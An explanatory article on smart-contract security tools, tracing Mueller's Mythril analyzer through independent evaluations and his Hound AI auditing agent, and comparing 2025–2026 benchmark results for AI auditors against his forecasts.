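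Two studies from those years suggest how common such contracts were. Krupp and Rossow (2018) built *teEther*, a tool that produces exploits from bytecode alone, and ran it on 38,757 distinct contracts. It generated working exploits for 815, or 2.1 percent. Mueller notes in his slides that teEther narrows its search in much the same way as Mythril. Torres and Steichen's group used their detector, HoneyBadger, to identify 690 honeypots among more than 2 million contracts. A manual check confirmed 87 percent of the contracts it reported.

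Many Ethereum contracts are copies. Without duplicates, HoneyBadger found 282 traps among 151,935 contracts, or about 0.2 percent, so exploitable contracts seem to have been roughly ten times as common as traps. The comparison is rough because the samples differ. The traps didn't make much money either. Torres and colleagues counted 240 victims, fewer than there were traps, and a total profit of just over $90,000, or about $375 per victim.

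### Mythril in independent tests

The best-known comparison of analyzers ranked Mythril first, but with a low score. Durieux, Abreu and colleagues built a framework called SmartBugs for *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2019) and used it to run nine tools under the same conditions, with up to 30 minutes per contract. They first tested the tools on 69 contracts in which they had marked the line and type of 115 flaws. A tool got credit only if it reported the right type of flaw at the right line.

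Mythril found 31 of the 115 flaws, or 27 percent. Slither came second with 20, and the tools' average was 12 percent. Mythril did best on arithmetic overflows (15 of 22) and reentrancy, the flaw behind the DAO theft (5 of 8). It found only 4 of 19 access-control flaws, which let strangers use functions they shouldn't. It found none of the seven denial-of-service flaws or the five that depend on a miner manipulating the clock. It also missed all 31 cases of predictable "random" numbers, as did every other tool. Excluding those cases, Mythril found 37 percent.

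The group then ran the tools on 47,518 contracts from the live blockchain. Mythril flagged 48 percent of them, and 93 percent were flagged by at least one tool (97 in the paper's abstract). Nobody knew which of these contracts were vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate, but it is hard to believe that nearly all were.

Two studies from 2020 had mixed results for Mythril. *A Framework and DataSet for Bugs in Ethereum Smart Contracts* found that it had the highest precision of nine tools. *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?* tested tools on 50 contracts with planted bugs and found that Mythril often misidentified the type of bug. For example, it reported a reentrancy bug as a failure to check the result of a call, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

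Newer results are worse for Mythril. In *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026), Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali tested six tools on 653 real contracts, some vulnerable and some safe, with a limit of 15 minutes each. They used Mythril 0.24.7, one release behind the current version. Their published precision and recall appear to be averages over vulnerable and safe contracts, so Mythril's recall figure greatly overstates its ability to find flaws. The table therefore gives contract counts calculated from their miss and false-positive rates. For each flaw, it also shows the tool with the best overall score.

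| Flaw | Mythril: found | Mythril: false alarms | Best tool: found | Best tool: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 19 of 95 | 6 of 90 | Confuzzius, 93 | 8 |
| Unprotected self-destruct | 67 of 220 | 4 of 89 | Slither, 112 | 23 |
| Arithmetic overflow | 7 of 63 | 0 of 96 | Osiris, 55 | 19 |

When Mythril reported one of these flaws, it was usually right, but it missed most of them. Confuzzius, which did so well on reentrancy, is a fuzzer with some light symbolic execution, a similar combination to the one in MythX. (The study left out subscription services, so it says nothing about how MythX itself would have done.)

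Mythril found two thirds of the overflows in 2019 but only a ninth of them in 2026. Contract size probably explains much of the difference. The 14 overflow examples in the SmartBugs set average 21 lines of code, and real contracts are usually much longer. The 15-minute time limit probably matters too. Mythril took an average of 8 to 12 minutes per contract in the 2026 test, so many runs must have come close to the limit or hit it.

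The low number of false alarms may not carry over to other flaws. *Enhancing Reliability of Symbolic Execution Tools for Smart Contract Analysis* (August 2026) ran unmodified Mythril on the Gigahorse benchmarks, a labeled collection of contracts. Mythril produced many false positives, in several categories, on contracts labeled safe. The study proposes extra rules to filter them out.

Other analyzers also perform poorly. *Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Smart Contracts* (2024) tested eight tools on 10,394 known flaws. They missed about half, and no more than 10 percent of their reports were correct. Combining tools helps, but Mythril is no longer an obvious one to include. In 2019 the best pair was Mythril and Slither, which together found 37 percent of the marked flaws. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) compared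 19 tools and a language model, and recommended combining Conkas, Slither and Smartcheck. Together, those three found up to 77 percent of the flaws in the paper's own collection.

Many people use Mythril anyway. Abdelaziz and colleagues surveyed 150 developers, auditors and others who work with contracts, recruited through an online panel, and found that about 51 percent had used Mythril and 77 percent had used Slither. About two thirds wanted results within ten minutes, and Slither takes under two seconds per contract. Neither tool gives much protection against the most expensive attacks. The same paper cites an earlier study of 127 major attacks on financial services run by contracts, in which the tools studied could not detect 75 percent of the attacks.

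### Mueller's departure

One of Mueller's last articles for MythX, listed in the ConsenSys Diligence blog archive under April 6, 2020, was about invariants, conditions that should hold whatever anyone does to a contract. He pointed out that checking them against the bytecode can expose errors the compiler introduced.

Mueller left ConsenSys in 2020 "to take a 4-years break", as he put it on Cantina. In May 2025, as an independent security researcher, he came second out of 25 in circuit-puzzles, a contest on Cantina, and won $20,096.

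## How does Mueller's AI auditor work, and what does Mueller expect of AI?

When Mueller returned to security work in 2025, he focused on protocols described as "niche" in his Cantina profile. All of his public earnings on the site come from his second-place prize in the circuit-puzzles contest.

While he was away, auditors had started trying out language models. In 2023 Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues at the audit firm OpenZeppelin tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 28 hacking puzzles. It solved 19 of the 23 published before its training data ended, but failed four of the five newer ones. Trail of Bits spent four months trying to build Codex, another OpenAI model, into its audits, and published its conclusion as *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023).

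Mueller told Sherlock in an interview (2025) that he too had experimented with AI auditing, "since the early GPT-3 days", but that only the latest models were finding interesting, complex bugs. He was looking back from October 2025, so the interview doesn't show what he expected of AI in 2023.

### From source files to suspicions

Hound, which Mueller released in September 2025, is an agent, meaning a program in which language models choose the next step, see the result and choose again. It addresses the problem that a model can take in only so much text at once, while the worst flaws in a large project often come from the way several files work together. Many tools handle this by searching for code that resembles the question. Mueller objects that such a search tends to bring up lookalikes. Hound instead follows recorded relationships between parts of the program:

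1. Hound cuts the source files into slices called cards and records the file and exact position of each one.
2. A model draws a graph of the system's overall architecture, then further graphs of particular aspects, such as who has permission to do what or how money moves. The nodes are things like functions and roles, and the edges are relations like "calls" or "guarded by". Both can point to the cards that contain the relevant code. The model also attaches notes to them, which are either observations or assumptions.
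3. A second model, the Strategist, plans the work. It gets the graphs and notes without any code, and proposes a few investigations, each with a reason for doing it now and a condition for stopping.
4. A third model, the Scout, picks the nodes that matter for an investigation. Hound then loads the cards attached to those nodes and their edges, and nothing else. The Scout can be a cheaper model, since the Strategist does most of the hard thinking.
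5. The Strategist turns what the Scout has gathered into hypotheses about vulnerabilities. Hound stores each hypothesis with its severity, its evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. The hypotheses persist between sessions, and the confidence changes as evidence comes in. At 0.1 or below, Hound rejects the hypothesis.
6. A last model, the Finalizer, reads the relevant source files and gives a verdict. Hound sets the confidence to 1 for a confirmed hypothesis and 0 for a rejected one, and leaves uncertain ones open for a person to check.

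Suppose four functions can pay out a lending program's reserve, and the notes include the assumption that only the owner can make these payouts. In the permissions graph, three of the functions have an edge to an ownership check and the fourth does not. The Strategist can notice the missing edge from the graph alone. The Scout then loads the fourth function and its callers, because the check might be in one of them.

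The weak point is the graphs. The Scout can load code only through them, so if the first model leaves out a function, the auditor will probably not examine it. The Finalizer reads whole files, but only to evaluate existing hypotheses.

### A sweep, then hunches

Hound begins with a broad sweep that favors components it has not yet visited. It measures progress as

*p* = *w* · (nodes visited / all nodes) + (1 − *w*) · (cards visited / all cards)

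where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. With *w* = 0.5, visiting 48 of 50 nodes and 160 of 200 cards gives 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88, so the sweep continues. At about 0.9 the Strategist gets different instructions. It now looks for contradictions between notes, large sums at risk and suspicious interactions between components, and can go on until time or money runs out. The measure counts visits, so a card that the Scout misunderstood raises *p* as much as one it understood.

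The paper also gives a formula for shifting gradually from one phase to the other and an ordered list of preferences for choosing investigations. The program puts these preferences into a prompt, and the model decides. Mueller is clear that the program does not compute a score, so the formulas are best read as describing what he wants the model to do.

Mythril's solver supplies input values that anyone can run to check a finding. In Hound, by contrast, a confidence of 0.9 is one model's opinion, and a confidence of 1 means that another model agreed. But Hound can look for mistakes in business logic, which Mythril cannot, and it works on any programming language, even if the code doesn't compile.

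Mueller had spent years building analyzers, but he left them out of Hound's core because, he writes, the best contest auditors rely mostly on a code editor and careful reading, and heavy static tools help only occasionally. He offers this as an intuition, without data. He does want to bring back some mechanical checking by having the agent write and run small tests during the audit to rule out wrong hypotheses early.

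### 34 of 109 known flaws

Mueller tested Hound on part of ScaBench, a collection of projects from audit contests, where many researchers examine the same code for prize money. Its README lists 31 projects with 555 known flaws, and Mueller used five projects with 109 flaws. He compared Hound with a "baseline analyzer". This is probably the one whose results come with the benchmark, which has GPT-5 read each file separately.

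| Project | Known flaws | Baseline: found / reported | Hound: found / reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Delegation | 17 | 0 / 10 | 2 / 42 |
| TN Contracts | 23 | 3 / 15 | 9 / 66 |
| Kinetiq | 25 | 3 / 22 | 5 / 128 |
| LamboWin | 14 | 2 / 14 | 5 / 54 |
| SecondSwap | 30 | 1 / 15 | 13 / 79 |
| All | 109 | 9 / 76 | 34 / 369 |

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws the tool reports. F1 combines them as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

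Hound: precision 34/369 = 9.2%, recall 34/109 = 31.2%, F1 = 14.2%

Baseline: precision 9/76 = 11.8%, recall 9/109 = 8.3%, F1 = 9.7%

The paper's table agrees with these baseline figures, but its text gives a slightly different precision of 12.2 percent and F1 of 9.8 percent, which would fit 74 reports instead of 76.

Hound's recall is almost four times the baseline's, and Hound found more flaws in every project. The improvement in F1 is much less certain, because it comes entirely from SecondSwap. In the other four projects, Hound found 21 of 79 flaws in 290 reports and the baseline found 8 in 61, so both have an F1 of 11.4 percent. Five projects are too few to tell whether SecondSwap or the other four are more typical.

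Someone using Hound would have had to review about 11 reports for each known flaw they found. At fifteen minutes per report, reviewing the reports for all five projects would take 92 hours. The true precision is probably somewhat higher than 9 percent because the scoring is strict. A second report of the same flaw counts as a false positive, and partial matches, of which Hound had five, do not count as finds. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a tool can lose points for reporting a real flaw that the original auditors missed. Nethermind, which sells an AI auditor called AuditAgent, wrote the scoring program.

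Mueller credits the gains to the graphs and the stored hypotheses, but he did not test Hound without them. The baseline could not see how files interact, so a much simpler agent that could open any file might have beaten it too. He also doesn't name the models Hound used, and a stronger model or more computing time could explain part of the difference. He ran the evaluation himself and published it in a paper that still contained a to-do list, which included checking the references.

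Mueller may also have helped build the benchmark. ScaBench's README names no author, and Nethermind calls the project "community-driven". But although Mueller's preprint of September 15, 2025 places Hound's code under his own GitHub account, another version of the paper and Good First Issue's *scabench-org/hound* both place it under ScaBench's. So he was at least close to the people who ran ScaBench, and the test was not clearly independent, although the flaws came from public contests and the scoring program from another company.

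### A forecast from Sherlock

Sherlock announced Mueller as research lead for its AI auditor on October 9, 2025, in the interview where he looked back to GPT-3. The interview is publicity for Sherlock, which sells the auditor, and nobody in it pressed Mueller on his claims.

Mueller had seen benchmarks in which models caught around a quarter of the bugs in audit contests, close to Hound's result. He thought this made AI a good "precursor to human audits" that would clear away the simpler flaws first. He believed that the most critical bugs depend on how the particular system works, and that AI would have to imitate how the best auditors think to find them. He expected that, with the right engineering, AI would reach the level of a senior human auditor "in the next few years".

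He sounded more confident five weeks later in Sherlock's *Inside the Lab* (2025), an interview promoting version 2 of the product. He said it found more high-impact bugs with fewer false positives, but gave no numbers, and described it as "approaching human-level performance". He expected people to stay "in the pilot seat for the foreseeable future", sorting the findings and weighing their technical severity against the effect on the business.

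Version 2 seems to share much of Hound's approach, since it also builds a model of the code and then confirms or rejects hypotheses. Mueller said the team was looking into adding fuzzing and symbolic execution, which he had combined in MythX.

Mueller has left little on the public record since that November. Work on Hound appears to have stalled when he changed jobs. As of December 2025, its code had last changed on October 15, six days after Sherlock's announcement.

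### The forecast after a year

AI auditors improved quickly in 2026. The main benchmark is EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it measures how well agents detect, patch and exploit severe flaws in contracts. The detection test uses 120 flaws from 40 contest projects, and the best agent at launch found 45.6 percent of them.

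Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test in March with 26 combinations of model, settings and agent software. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.5 percent of the flaws. But most of the contests had ended before August 2025, so the models could have seen the answers in training. To address this, Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. Opus 4.6 did better on these, with 13 of the 20 that could be graded, so it can't have been relying on memory alone. But the rankings were unstable, and one version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the contest flaws and last of eight on the real attacks.

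The flaws the agents missed support what Mueller said about context. Agents easily caught missing permission checks and simple overflows but did badly on flaws that depended on how several contracts interacted or on the rules of one system. In a project called Sequence, all 26 combinations missed both flaws, and Opus 4.6 described the code containing one of them as secure. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents as a first filter before human auditors, much as Mueller had in October.

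Newer models did much better on the same 120 flaws. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, tested models that were current in late May, first on their own and then with access to 83 "skills", which are folders of written auditing instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. (Ten of the skills include Mythril as a tool.)

| Model | Found alone | Found with skills | Reports per find, with skills |
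|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79 (66%) | 97 (81%) | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 (52%) | 64 (53%) | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 (39%) | 50 (42%) | 3.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 (30%) | 41 (34%) | 7.7 |

GPT-5.5 was the only model that opened skills in all 40 audits. Opus 4.8 never opened one, so its two extra finds were presumably luck.

These scores cannot be compared directly with Mueller's "quarter" or with Hound's 31 percent, because ScaBench includes minor flaws and EVMbench only severe ones. EVMbench also has errors. OpenZeppelin (2026) found at least four entries for flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. Those errors are too few to explain a rise from 46 to 81 percent within months.

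Results on real attacks are lower. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 541 past incidents. The best agent scored 37.5 percent on detecting the flaws, 43.7 percent on exploiting them and 23.4 percent on repairing them. In March, none of the 110 exploitation attempts that Peng and colleagues ran on real attacks made a profit. By June, GPT-5.5 could take a simulated $57.4 million across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. This is a large change in three months, although the two tests differ and the models' training data may have included the older incidents.

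Whether these results match a senior auditor's work depends on what one expects of a senior auditor, and none of these studies gave one the same task. A contest's answer key combines the flaws found by all the contestants, and a single expert would probably miss many of them. GPT-5.5 with skills may therefore already be as good as a senior auditor at finding severe flaws, less than a year into Mueller's "few years". Gao and colleagues quote a stronger claim from May 2026 by Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, who called coding agents "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities".

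A senior auditor also has to know which suspicions to drop. Even GPT-5.5 made three reports for every listed flaw it found. Some of the extra reports may describe real flaws, because EVMbench lists only a selection of each project's flaws, but a client would need someone to check them. Nethermind reports that adding a review stage to AuditAgent, similar in purpose to Hound's Finalizer, cut its reports on EVMbench from 3,230 to 798 and lowered recall from 74 to 67 percent. That still leaves about ten reports for every listed flaw found, close to Hound's ratio.

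Meanwhile, auditors who use AI tools seem to be doing well. Trail of Bits, whose 2023 trial had gone badly, now says that its AI-assisted auditors find 200 bugs a week on suitable projects. This fits what Mueller described in November 2025, when he said AI would do much of the searching and people would decide what matters. His forecast looks too cautious about how much of the searching AI can do. It is harder to say how long people will be needed for the rest, because the newest models in these tests date from May 2026 and no benchmark yet measures false positives well.
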